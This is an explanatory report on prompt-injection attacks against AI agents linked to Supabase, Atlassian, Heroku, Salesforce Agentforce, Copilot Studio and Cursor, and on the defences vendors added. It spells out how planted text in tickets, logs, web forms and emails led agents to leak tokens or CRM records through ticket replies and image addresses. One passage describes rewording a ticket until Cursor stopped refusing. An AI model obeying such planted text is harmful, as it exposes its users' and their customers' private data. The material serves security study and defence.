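A developer using Cursor could not have adopted tptacek's design. At first tptacek said this was because Cursor has just one context, but he later clarified that it almost certainly uses several, none of them designed as a security boundary. Cursor is also a closed product, so its users can't rearrange those contexts or put their own code between them. When the agent in the demonstration fetched a ticket, the text went straight into the conversation where the model would write its next query.

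The same limitation weakens Tansive's roles. Its author switches between them with a toggle in Cursor. The toggle changes which tools are available but doesn't remove what the model has already read. A developer might open Vic's ticket as an App Developer and then switch to DevOps Engineer in the same chat. Vic's instructions would still be in the context, and the new role lets the model read the tokens and edit existing support messages, so the model could copy the tokens into Vic's message. Starting a new chat for each role avoids this, but the developer has to remember to do it every time.

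Supabase later recommended CaMeL, a published design that also keeps untrusted data away from the model that controls the tools. It recommended this only to customers who run the whole system, including the model. It advised everyone never to connect an agent directly to production data.

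## How Supabase changed its tool server, 2025 to 2026

Supabase had already changed its server by the time General Analysis's attack drew wide attention in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, according to a Supabase engineer, the company had edited its documentation to steer users towards read-only mode, which stops an agent from changing the database. It had also begun wrapping SQL query results in a warning not to obey commands found in them, and had written automated tests to check that even weak models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, resisted the attack. The engineer said the published attack then stopped working, but he gave no figures, and he warned that any database with private data remained at risk.

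### The dispute over disclosure

The engineer also complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered the company's messages. Under such a process, researchers report a weakness privately and give the company time to repair it before they publish. The complaint is one side's account and includes no dates, so it's hard to judge whether the researchers ignored the messages or missed them. Supabase didn't repeat the complaint when it wrote about the attack at length in September.

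The case for private disclosure is weaker here than for an ordinary bug. No update could have removed the weakness, and Invariant had published the same kind of attack on GitHub's server in May, so secrecy would have protected few people. But Supabase was still adding warnings to its documentation in July, and with notice it might have got them to customers sooner. The researchers could also have tested their attack on the wrapped results and reported the outcome.

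### What each control does

The bicycle-hire company shows how much each control can do once a model obeys Vic's message. The agent would then have this access:

| Control | Read Vic's message | Read the tokens | Post them in Vic's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read-only mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Project scoping | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
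| Feature groups, with database tools on | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Manual approval | If the developer approves | If the developer approves | If the developer approves |

With wrapping, the server sends the same rows as before but surrounds them with text that discourages the model from following commands in the data. This can help only if the model follows that text. PolicyLayer's *execute_sql* reproduces a similar warning from the tool's description, which the model sees before it makes any query. Both warnings add more text for a model that already has trouble distinguishing commands from data. Attackers can also read the wording in advance and prepare for it, because the server is open source. The commenter tptacek compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's program code before running it, which he said had never worked. Supabase tells users that wrapping is "not foolproof".

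The tests run the whole chain, with a real model querying a database, and Supabase chose weak models because it considers them easier to fool. But the tests have a similar limit, because each one repeats only the attack its author wrote. Ye and colleagues showed that reworking an attack can be enough to get it past models that resist the plain version.

Read-only mode is the only setting in the table that blocks the post regardless of what the model and the developer do. The tool server runs every query as a PostgreSQL user without write permission, so the database itself rejects any attempt to add a message to ticket 12. This is more reliable than having the tool server check the queries. Datadog Security Labs' *Mcp Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) describes how researchers used an ordinary SQL injection to get past the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL.

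Read-only mode stops the agent from writing the tokens into the database, but the agent can still read the private rows that hold them, so the tokens still enter its context. If the client can also open web pages or is connected to GitHub's server, the agent could send the tokens out through either. Supabase acknowledged in September 2025 that prompt injection remained its main concern even in read-only mode.

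Read-only mode once covered only the database tools, according to an older version of the server's instructions preserved in Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*. An agent might therefore still have published the tokens by deploying an Edge Function, a small program that Supabase runs at a web address. By July 2026, read-only mode also disabled the tool that deploys Edge Functions and ten others that make changes, according to Supabase.

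Project scoping limits the agent to one Supabase project instead of every project in the organisation. This would matter a lot to a freelancer who keeps several clients' databases together, but it doesn't protect the bicycle-hire company, whose tickets and tokens are in the same database. Feature groups let a user withhold whole sets of tools, such as those for Edge Functions. However, the attack needs only `execute_sql`, and withholding the database tools removes much of the reason for connecting the server.

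The client controls manual approval, so Supabase can recommend it but can't enforce it. The company also experimented with classifiers, models that look for dangerous content. They may catch a careless attacker but can miss hostile text in unfamiliar wording.

### September 2025: keep agents away from production

In its September post, Supabase discussed the wrapped results and classifiers under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong". The company wrote that these guardrails had reduced the risk but not removed it, so it advised customers never to connect an agent to production data and to use development databases or anonymised data instead.

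This is the strongest protection Supabase offers, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But the data in the test database has to be fake. A developer who copies the live tables for testing also copies Vic's message and the real tokens, and removing customers' names wouldn't remove the tokens. Vic couldn't read a reply posted in the copy, but the agent might be able to send him the tokens another way.

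Getting people to follow the advice is difficult because many of them, as Supabase had just conceded, had no separate test environment. The problem may have grown since then. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases. Some of those projects may have no one who would think to set up a test version. Supabase makes some allowance for this in its documentation, which tells users who must connect real data to turn on read-only mode.

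### The hosted server and its defaults

Until October 2025, developers typically ran Supabase's server on their own computers and gave it a personal access token with all their account's permissions. Supabase (2025) then launched a hosted server, which clients reach at a web address and users authorise by logging in through a browser. Developers no longer needed a token that they could easily publish by accident with their code. The hosted server also let web-based agents such as ChatGPT connect.

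The new login didn't narrow the agent's access, because users had to grant either every permission or none. In May 2026 Supabase was still telling people who set up the login by hand to grant write access to everything. Some users also stayed on the old server. In *Update Supabase MCP listing to use remote server*, a Supabase maintainer reported heavy traffic through the old server from Google's code editor Antigravity, probably because the editor still listed it.

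Whether a user gets read-only mode on the hosted server depends on which address they copy. Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scoping "by default", and says that the addresses in its dashboard and documentation include both settings. But the sample configuration in the server's README gives the plain address, which has neither setting, so an agent connected that way can write to databases and reach every project in the account.

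### Tokens with fewer permissions

Supabase's engineer said in July 2025 that the company was working on finer permissions, which became available to everyone 15 months later. In August 2026 the company began offering a small group of users tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions (Supabase, 2026). These didn't yet work with the tool server, so anyone who needed a token to connect an agent still had to create one with full access. On 6 October the company made the limited tokens generally available and the tool server began checking their permissions on every call, as the trade site Firerun reported in *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026).

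A limited token is safer than a setting in the address because the restriction is part of the credential. If the developer forgets to ask for read-only mode, a token without database write permission still allows only read-only queries. But developers can still create full-access tokens. These also cover projects created after the token, according to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*.

The new permissions also don't distinguish between tables. To use `execute_sql`, a token needs read permission for the database, which covers both the tickets and `integration_tokens`. In September 2025 Supabase said it was working on "data-level permissions", which could have let the bicycle-hire company's agent read messages but not tokens. The published list of permissions includes nothing that fine-grained.

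Supabase lets developers work on a branch, a separate test version of a project, and later merge the changes into production. Initially, a token limited to development branches could also perform the merge. Because a merge carries over changes to the database's structure, a hijacked agent could in principle have loosened an access policy on the live database without querying it. Since 12 November 2026, such a merge has required write permission for production, according to Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026). The change doesn't affect full-access tokens.

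In August, Supabase (2026) also began letting larger companies manage Claude's access through their existing login system. Each employee's agent then has that employee's role, so an employee with read-only access has a read-only agent. A developer's agent can still do whatever the developer can, including things the developer never asked for.

### Access through row-level security

Supabase had also promised a tool server that would respect a project's existing row-level security policies. It has since released this for an app's users, but not for the developer's agent. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, October 2026) describes how a company can build a tool server for its own customers. Each call runs as the signed-in customer, without the `service_role` key that bypassed the policies in General Analysis's demonstration. If Ana connects Claude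 to the bicycle-hire company's app, her agent can read her ticket, but not Vic's ticket or the tokens.

The policies protect less when the user has broad access. If a support worker at the company used such a server, Vic could use his message to tell the agent to copy Ana's ticket into his. The policies would allow this because support workers can read and answer every ticket. The copying would expose Ana's details, though not the tokens.

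Supabase also promised a production mode, a project setting that would block riskier behaviour when real customer data was involved. The server's README listed no such setting in July 2026.

### October 2026: agents return to production

Supabase has become more willing to let agents into production. In *Operate with confidence*, Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) invited customers to have a coding agent check their live projects for errors, security problems and slow queries, in some cases every hour. This is hard to reconcile with the "never" of 2025. The setup is more careful than the one General Analysis attacked, though, because the agent connects to a single project in read-only mode and is prompted to ignore instructions in log messages and query results.

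A scheduled run can't stop to ask for approval, however, so the customer has to approve tools in advance. Eubank and colleagues sensibly recommend approving only the read-only tools that a check needs. But logs can contain text from anyone who visits the site, and if the approved tools include `execute_sql`, the agent can also read private tables.

The agent's other tools determine whether the data can then get out. At the start of each run, the agent fetches Supabase's current list of checks. If it uses a general web tool for this, that tool could also send data to an attacker's site. Customers can also have the agent send its reports elsewhere, such as to an issue in the project tracker Linear. This is safe only if outsiders can't read the issue.

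Some checks, such as the daily security check, shouldn't need access to the tables. That check looks at failed logins and the findings of Supabase's security advisor, an automatic review of the project's settings. The new token system has separate permissions for logs and advisors, so a token with only those two should be enough. The agent then couldn't query `integration_tokens` even if text in a log entry led it to try. But the published instructions don't suggest such a token. They have the customer log in through a browser and put the read-only setting in the address.

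## Summer 2025: other vendors' servers, and write tools as the way out for stolen data

In June and July 2025, security companies reported attacks on three more official tool servers, those of Atlassian, Heroku and Neon. The instructions again arrived in text that an outsider could write. In the Atlassian case, the stolen data also left through an ordinary write tool, as it had in GitHub's pull request and Supabase's ticket message. This kind of exit, a write-back channel, is harder to block than the links and images that researchers had used against earlier AI products.

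### Atlassian: one ticket as entry and exit

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track their work. Jira Service Management adds a portal where customers and other outsiders can file tickets. Atlassian released its tool server in May 2025. On 19 June, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on companies that use the server with such a portal.

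In the demonstration, an outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer has an agent process it. The agent follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data and writes it into the same ticket. The outsider then reads the data in the ticket, without ever connecting to Atlassian's tool server.

In their post, Waizel and colleagues give no success rate and don't say whether the client prompted the engineer to approve the reply. They also ran a web search that turned up many companies with Atlassian service portals, which they present as potential targets. But only companies whose staff answer tickets with an agent are exposed to this attack, and the search can't show how many do.

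Cato also described a scenario, which it didn't test, in which an attacker uses the write tool to spread malware inside a company. The attacker takes over the email account of a partner company and files a request for a new feature. When a product manager uses an agent to answer it, the agent comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. An employee who follows the link gets malware.

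Willison (2025) couldn't tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything and found it hard to see what it could fix, since one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta. In a note to customers, Atlassian calls connecting an agent a "customer-elected action" and advises them to grant minimal access and require approval before any change to data. This division of responsibility is reasonable for the client, which Atlassian doesn't control, but less convincing for the server, because Atlassian chooses the server's tools and where they can write.

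### Heroku and Neon

Heroku runs web apps for developers. Tramlines, a start-up selling a filter for tool calls, examined the official Heroku server that developers ran on their own computers. In *Show HN*, the company's representative on Hacker News, coderinsan (2025), called the server "a security nightmare" because so many of its tools could make changes.

567 Labs' *MCP Security Exploits and Defense Strategies* describes the attack in its account of a talk by Vitor Balocco of the security company Runlayer. The attacker requests a nonexistent page on a developer's app, with instructions in the web address. Heroku records the failed request in the app's log. When the developer later asks an agent to check the log, the agent follows the instructions and transfers ownership of the app to the attacker. 567 Labs lists this among real-world breaches, but it appears to be Tramlines' own research,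 with no known victim.

Anyone who can visit a public app can leave text in its log, so this attack, unlike the Atlassian one, doesn't need a ticket form. The attacker needs a Heroku account to receive the app, according to the description of the transfer tool on Glama, a directory of tool servers. The developer must be the app's owner or a team administrator.

The attack only partly fits the lethal trifecta. The agent changes who is allowed to read the data, so it doesn't have to read any private data or send any text out itself. Any tool that can share a folder, invite a user or transfer an app could be used the same way, so a search for dangerous tools should include those that grant access as well as those that send messages.

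After Tramlines reported the problem, Heroku removed the tools that manage logs and deployments from its hosted server, according to coderinsan. Without the log tool, the agent can't read the attacker's text by this route, but it also can't use the log to help a developer find out why an app crashed. Tramlines complained that Heroku had "nerfed" the server, but it had a commercial reason to dislike this remedy because it offered its own filter as a way to keep such tools.

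A year later, in August 2026, researchers from the company Tenet showed that planted log entries could still steer agents connected to the monitoring and security services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, as SC Media reported. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the attacker put instructions in the part of a request that normally identifies the visitor's browser. Cloudflare blocked the request but logged the instructions. The agent read the log through one tool server and had permission to make changes through another.

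Tramlines praised Sentry's server in 2025 for constraining inputs and having few tools that change anything. This design limits the harm an agent can do through Sentry, but not what the agent does with another company's tools after reading a hostile log entry.

There is less evidence about Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases as Supabase does. In the Hacker News discussion of the Supabase attack, preserved on the site frontpage, the Tramlines representative wrote that Tramlines had found a similar exploit in Neon's official server, but gave no details there. Willison replied that it was the same vulnerability, because Neon's server could also be set up for read and write access. His reasoning applies to any server that lets an agent run any SQL it writes, if outsiders can add text to the database and see some of its contents.

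Neon says it now offers a read-only mode, which users turn on by unchecking "Full access" at login or by adding a line to their configuration. For a time neither method worked. Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), a developer's note from 14 January, explains that the server's code always set the read-only flag to false, so users who had granted only read access could still use tools that create projects or delete branches. Anyone relying on such a setting may want to test it by asking the agent to make a harmless change and checking whether the server refuses.

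### Why a write-back channel suits an attacker

The table below compares the Atlassian and Heroku demonstrations with the two against GitHub and Supabase. If Willison is right about Neon, its row would match Supabase's.

| Integration | What the agent reads from outsiders | Private data within reach | Write that gives it away | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Issues on public repositories | Private repositories | Opening a pull request | Anyone |
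| Supabase | Support messages stored in the database | Every table | Adding a row with `execute_sql` | The customer who opened the ticket |
| Atlassian | Service-desk tickets | Internal data the engineer can see | Writing in the ticket | The person who filed the ticket |
| Heroku | Web addresses in the app's log | The whole app | Transferring the app | The new owner |

In every row, the service itself delivers the stolen data or app, so the attacker doesn't have to run a server to collect it. A security team won't see a strange web address, because the agent contacts only the company whose integration the user installed.

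The attacker also benefits because users have good reason to approve the tool that sends replies. People connect an agent to a service desk partly so that it can answer tickets. An engineer who has clicked "always allow" for replies has also allowed the agent to send out stolen data in them, probably without realizing it.

The theft leaves a record that looks like ordinary work. Neon advises customers to track which tools an agent calls and which queries it runs. This can catch an agent that behaves oddly, such as Neon's example of one that repeatedly queries the wrong database. But at a service desk, it would show that an engineer's account had read some internal issues and then replied to a ticket, as engineers do all day. To detect the theft, someone would have to read the reply and know that the customer shouldn't have the information in it.

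A write-back channel has drawbacks for the attacker too. The stolen data stays in the victim's system, where an employee may come across it next to the instructions that caused the leak. On GitHub, other strangers can also read the pull request. In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker could get the evidence deleted, but not every integration lets an outsider do that. A Heroku developer will presumably soon notice that an app has a new owner.

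### Exits through links and images

An agent can also leak data without any write tool. The attacker sets up a website that records every address visitors request, then injects text instructing the agent to request an address on that site with the private data added to the end. The page doesn't need to exist, because the request alone delivers the data.

GitLab's chatbot, Duo, could leak data because it displayed images in its answers. According to 567 Labs, hidden instructions told Duo to find private sales figures, encode them and put them in the address of an image. The user's device then sent the figures to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so instructions in an uploaded PDF could make the agent send data out in what looked like a search. Researchers later found that a link-fetching tool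 in Rovo, Atlassian's own agent, could leak data in a similar way.

Pluto Security reports a related weakness in Apify's official server, which lets agents browse the web. A malicious page could make the agent fetch a second address chosen by the attacker, and that request could leak any private data already in the conversation. Apify called the underlying problem "probably unsolvable".

A network filter can often stop these leaks. The company lists the sites its agents and browsers may contact and blocks all others, so the request never reaches the attacker's site, even if the model has followed all of the attacker's instructions. The vendor can also block images from unknown sites inside its product, usually with little inconvenience to users. Willison lists more than a dozen leaks from AI products since 2023 and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the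 route the data took out.

The same filter doesn't stop a write-back channel. When the agent posts private data in a ticket, its request goes to Atlassian, which the filter has to allow for the integration to work. The attacker then reads the ticket from a computer outside the company's network, where the filter has no effect.

Even for links, the filter works only if outsiders can't collect data from any site on the list. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that credentials and code could be stolen through Google's code editor Antigravity, which had a list of permitted sites. Willison explains in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the list included a site where anyone can set up an address and have requests to it recorded. Including that site was an oversight, and Google could remove it. GitHub and Atlassian's service desk pose the same problem by design, because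 they exist partly to show outsiders what others have written.

### Removing the write tools

Removing the write tools, or limiting them to reading as Supabase's read-only mode does, would have stopped all four attacks in the table.

Removing write tools prevents more useful work in some services than in others. Suppose a customer files a ticket at a software company because invoices won't send. An internal Jira issue lists a repair due on Thursday and names another customer with the same fault. Without write tools, the agent can find the date, but the engineer has to send the reply, which adds little work for one ticket but a lot for two hundred. Atlassian advertises its server for summarising work, creating issues or pages, and carrying out tasks with several steps. Only the summarising would be unaffected.

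A GitHub agent without write tools could explain a bug but not propose a fix. People who analyse a database lose much less without write tools, since they mostly need to read. Cockroach Labs, another database company, makes access to its hosted server read-only by default and lets customers opt in to writes. The company says this is to prevent unintended changes to data, but for customers who keep the default, it also prevents attackers from using the server's write tools to get stolen data out.

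Waizel and colleagues suggest a variant in which the company's network blocks, or raises an alert on, calls to tools such as those that create, add or edit. A rule that looked only for those words in tool names would miss two of the four exits, Supabase's `execute_sql` and Heroku's transfer tool. The company would have to work out what each server's tools do, then check again when the vendor adds one.

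Link and image exits would remain in any case, so a company that removes write tools also needs the network filter.

### Asking for approval before each write

Approval prompts could also have stopped all four attacks if the user had read them. The Heroku prompt would have been the easiest to refuse, because it would have shown the app's name and a stranger's email address. The Supabase prompt would have been harder, because the data was inside a database query.

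Atlassian recommends approval for every action that changes data, while Willison recommends it at least for replies that an attacker might see. Willison's narrower rule is probably safer in practice, because an engineer who has just approved thirty changes to internal labels is less likely to read the next reply. But it requires the client or server to identify which writes outsiders can see, and it would not stop the agent in Cato's partner scenario from adding fake links to internal issues.

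The main drawback of requiring approval is that an agent can't work unattended, for example to clear the ticket queue overnight. During the day, approval may add little work at a service desk where staff already check replies before sending them. In the invoice example, the engineer would see the other customer's name in the draft and could delete it. Approval works less well when the engineer doesn't know which facts are confidential, or when the private data looks like an error code.

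Vendors still rely heavily on user approval. In a guide it updated on 22 November 2026, Neon tells users to always review and authorise the model's actions before they run.

### No public writes after a private read

The last remedy, which a Hacker News commenter proposed after the GitHub attack, is to ban public writes once the agent has read private data. 567 Labs recommends a broader version that blocks every tool that can communicate externally.

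A ban on public writes suits GitHub well because its server can check whether a repository is public. The rule would also block some legitimate work, such as moving a finished feature from a private repository to a public one, but a developer can do that by hand.

In the other three cases, a rule against public writes would fail if "public" meant visible to everyone. For example, only the attacker and the company's staff could read the Atlassian ticket. The rule would have to stop the agent from writing anywhere that is readable by someone who isn't entitled to the data the agent has seen. Atlassian could in principle check this, because it knows who can see each ticket and each internal issue. Supabase doesn't know which tables an application displays, so the customer would have to supply and update a list of them.

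With this stricter definition, the rule would stop the theft at Atlassian, but it would also block much of a support agent's work. In the invoice example, the agent couldn't tell the customer about Thursday after reading the internal issue. The date and the other customer's name come from the same page and would go out in the same reply, so a rule based on what the agent has read can't allow one and block the other. An engineer who has to approve the reply can, if they are paying attention, so approval is the better choice for a service desk.

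Heroku needs a different rule, because transferring an app publishes nothing and the agent may have read only a log. Heroku could refuse any call that gives an outsider control of an app, and have developers make transfers on its website. They seldom do this, so they would lose very little.

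## July to September 2025: web forms, helpdesk queues and inboxes as entry points

Companies publish contact forms and support addresses so that strangers can write to them. Between July and September 2025, the security companies Zenity and Noma Security showed how such messages could make AI agents give away customer records and a developer's credentials. Their targets included Agentforce, Salesforce's built-in agent product, and an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents.

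### Stored text and a later reader

A company can't protect a public form by restricting who may write to it. The software also stores each message alongside those from real customers. Suppose the bicycle-hire company has a web form for businesses that want bicycles for their staff. In March, Vic fills it in under an invented name and adds instructions for an AI agent below his enquiry. The sales system saves his text with two hundred genuine enquiries. In May, an employee asks an agent which enquiries still need an answer, and the agent reads Vic's text while it has the employee's access to all the other enquiries.

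Vic doesn't have to know who will read his message, or when. The delay also makes the theft harder to trace. If the company learns in June that its customer list has leaked, its records for May show only that an employee entitled to read enquiries asked about them, but the text that caused the leak arrived two months earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) doubts that administrators would know what to search for in Microsoft's records of agent activity. An investigator who worked out which records the agent read could still open Vic's enquiry and find the instructions.

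That clue is weaker if the message looks innocent. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) describes an attack that Noma calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. An outsider sends an ordinary request to a support inbox or web form, and the workflow carries it out with its own permissions, without checking whether the sender was entitled to ask. Both the outsider's message and the workflow's resulting request then look routine to an investigator.

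### ForcedLeak

Noma's attack on Agentforce, which it named ForcedLeak, began with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's website. Salesforce saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer, in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of its contacts and sales. According to Martin's *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025), any company that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on could have been exposed.

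The researchers first looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. In Noma's report, which Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted on a forum, the first-name and company fields hold 40 characters each, and the last-name and email fields 80. The description field holds 42,000, or about 7,000 words of English. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker submits a lead with instructions in the description field.
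2. An employee asks Agentforce to check that lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results.
3. The agent reads the description, and the attacker's text enters its context (U).
4. The agent follows the instructions and looks up the email addresses of the company's leads (P).
5. The agent ends its answer with an image whose web address contains those email addresses. The employee's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address (W).

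Much as in the GitLab Duo leak, the employee's browser sends the data, as *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) explains. Salesforce's defence against this was a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load images from. But the policy still listed a domain that Salesforce had let expire. The researchers bought it for $5 and used it to collect the data. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* adds that a theft through a trusted Salesforce domain would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

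Noma says the theft would have been impossible without getting around the policy, but the expired domain may not have been the only way to do that. The policy also allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com, where customers of Amazon's cloud service can run their own programs. An attacker might have collected the data there instead, though Noma doesn't report trying this.

The requests that reached Noma's server are good evidence that the whole attack worked, but Noma gives no success rate. It calls the employee's question its "final optimized prompt", which suggests that the researchers adjusted the wording to suit the attack. A salesperson could plausibly write such a request, but it tells the agent to answer the lead's questions, and the attacker had written the instructions for the theft as a list of questions. The agent therefore had some reason to treat them as part of its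 task, as the agent in the GitHub case did when the owner asked it to address the issues. A request to summarise the lead would have been a harder test.

The researchers also found that Agentforce would answer a general-knowledge question about mixing colours, which they took as a sign that its scope was too wide. Restricting the agent to sales topics would have done little to prevent the theft, because a request for leads' email addresses is about sales.

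Noma reported the weakness on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and introduced its main fix on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. CVSS rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, but it does not measure how often a model follows instructions submitted through a web form. ForcedLeak initially scored 9.1 and was later raised to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

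### Salesforce's list of trusted addresses

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and corrected its content security policy. It then added a second control, described in Willison's *ForcedLeak*, to stop agents from producing links to untrusted sites. Administrators list the outside sites that agents may link to, but don't need to list Salesforce's standard addresses. In the web app's agent chat, according to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Salesforce replaces any untrusted address in an answer with a notice before the browser displays the answer. This removes both links that an employee might click and images that would load automatically.

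The protection depends on what administrators put on the list. They can use wildcards to allow every address under a domain, and the list applies to the company's whole Salesforce account, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An entry added for another purpose may therefore also let agents send data to that address.

Even a well-known site can be risky to trust. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, its instructions for a newer agent, gives docs.google.com as an example of an address to add. PromptArmor used that site to extract data from the email program Superhuman. Injected instructions made Superhuman's AI assistant build an address that would submit a Google form filled in with the contents of the user's emails, and then present the address as an image. A Salesforce administrator who needs Google's site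 can reduce the risk by blocking images from it, as PromptArmor advises for any site that doesn't need to supply them, but an employee could still send the data by clicking a link.

Glean, which makes an AI assistant for companies, also checks where a web address came from. Its policy can remove an address unless a trusted tool returned it, the user typed it or its domain is on a list of trusted domains. In ForcedLeak, the agent created a new image address by adding the stolen data, so this policy would have caught it if the domain wasn't on the list. But if the expired domain was still on the list, Glean's rule would have let the image through too.

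Neither policy stops the agent from following instructions entered in the form. In an alert quoted by the news site The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce acknowledged this by describing its control as protection for use "after a successful prompt injection". PromptArmor points out that removing addresses from answers doesn't restrict the agent's tools, which need other defences such as human approval.

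In ForcedLeak, the attacker could also have received data through the email that the employee asked the agent to write, because the attacker was the lead it was addressed to. The instructions could have told the agent to include other leads' addresses in that email as plain text. Salesforce would have had no link to remove, so the employee would have had to notice the addresses in the draft. Noma didn't test this. Public forms remained an entry point, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) lists further attacks through them, known as ShareLeak and PipeLeak.

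### A customer-service agent that reads every email

Zenity's attack on a Copilot Studio agent worked without any employee involvement. Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent built by the consulting company McKinsey as a flagship example of what Copilot Studio could do. The agent read incoming email, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right representative. Zenity attacked only a simplified replica of this agent, which it had built and connected to Salesforce.

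Zenity's researchers first found out what the agent could reach, a stage that *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) calls discovery. They got the agent to email them the names of its tools and reference files, whereas the researchers in the Supabase demonstration already knew the name of the table they wanted to steal. In a second email they asked for the contents of one of those files, and in another they told the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send them too.

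Each email triggered the agent on arrival, so the attacker didn't have to wait for an employee to ask it a question, and no one was asked to approve the reply. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the result as the theft of the entire CRM, but the reply it shows contained dozens of records, as many as would fit. An attacker could presumably get more records by sending more emails, but Zenity doesn't show anyone copying a large database in full this way.

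Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity published its account on 7 July. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a classifier, which blocked the emails used in the demonstration. Zenity warned that other wordings would get through but gave no example.

Sentry made a similarly narrow fix in June 2026, after Tenet's researchers sent it fake error reports that coding agents later read. Sentry blocked the specific text used in the test, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Tenet's test is stronger evidence of real-world exposure than Zenity's replica, because agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless code.

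Zenity also found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, SecurityWeek reported. This count doesn't show how many could both read private data and send it to a stranger.

Zenity Labs recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent that reads an inbox. This suits an agent that serves a few colleagues, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from people the company doesn't know. For that inbox, limiting who the agent can email would be more practical. If the agent only has to forward requests to representatives, the company can restrict its email tool to internal addresses. A malicious email might still make the agent collect customer records, but the agent could send them only to an employee.

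### A helpdesk ticket in a code editor

On 1 August 2025, Simakov, a Zenity researcher, published an attack that reaches the AI coding agent Cursor through Zendesk, a helpdesk service, and Jira, where developers track their work. Some companies automatically copy Zendesk tickets into Jira, so an outsider can put text there by emailing the support address. A developer who asks Cursor to deal with the ticket may not know that an outsider wrote it. Zenity found hundreds of email systems that open Jira tickets automatically, according to SecurityWeek.

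Simakov first wrote a ticket that openly asked for secret keys, and Cursor refused. After Simakov reworded the ticket, Cursor found a login token in the developer's code. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a second post in the series, Simakov describes two ways to send such a token out. Cursor could put it in a comment on the Jira ticket, which would reach the attacker if the company also copied comments back to Zendesk. Cursor could also request a page on the attacker's site with the token in the address.

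A second test targeted dummy Amazon cloud credentials in a file outside the project. Cursor refused several attempts before one worked. Cursor then prepared to send the credentials out, but the test stopped there because Simakov had switched off automatic approval as a precaution. Cursor's External-File Protection setting was on but didn't stop the agent from reading the file.

Cato's Atlassian demonstration in June had also started with a ticket, but the agent collected Atlassian data. Here the secrets were on the developer's own computer, so tighter Jira permissions wouldn't have protected them.

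Cursor's team replied on 30 June that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to tool servers with trusted content. Developers may find it hard to judge which content to trust, since Jira looks like an internal system and somebody else may have connected it to the helpdesk. Zenity Labs suggests that companies trace where the data behind each tool server comes from. An administrator could do this once for all developers, but would have to repeat it whenever somebody connected a new source.

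### Filtering and labelling submissions

After ForcedLeak, Noma told Salesforce customers to check and clean the text in their forms and to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions. The search matters because planted instructions can stay in a lead until something triggers them, and a filter that the bicycle-hire company adds in April doesn't remove what Vic wrote in March.

Stripping markup, the code that formats text and displays images, would have removed the ready-made image code from Noma's submission. Sales enquiries rarely need markup, so little would be lost. But an attacker can describe the image in ordinary words and have the agent write the code. Zenity's emails got data out without any image, so stripping markup would not have stopped them.

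Noma's instructions took up only about 400 characters, so they would have fit even if the field's limit had been cut from 42,000 characters to 500. A company could reduce the limit to 80 characters, the length of the last-name field, which Noma considered too short for the attack, but customers could then barely describe what they wanted.

Salesforce also offers an injection detector, which is still in trial. PromptArmor warns that customers who turn it on appear to let Salesforce train AI on their data. Workflow Identity Hijacking uses ordinary requests, which contain little for a detector that looks for hostile wording to flag.

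Marking records as external can help if software acts on the mark. Experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that a label only the model sees is weak protection. Software could, for example, block an agent that has opened a marked record from accessing other customers' records for the rest of the session. The mark would have to stay attached when Zendesk copies a ticket into Jira, or the developer's agent would treat the stranger's text like a colleague's.

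### A separate agent for first reading

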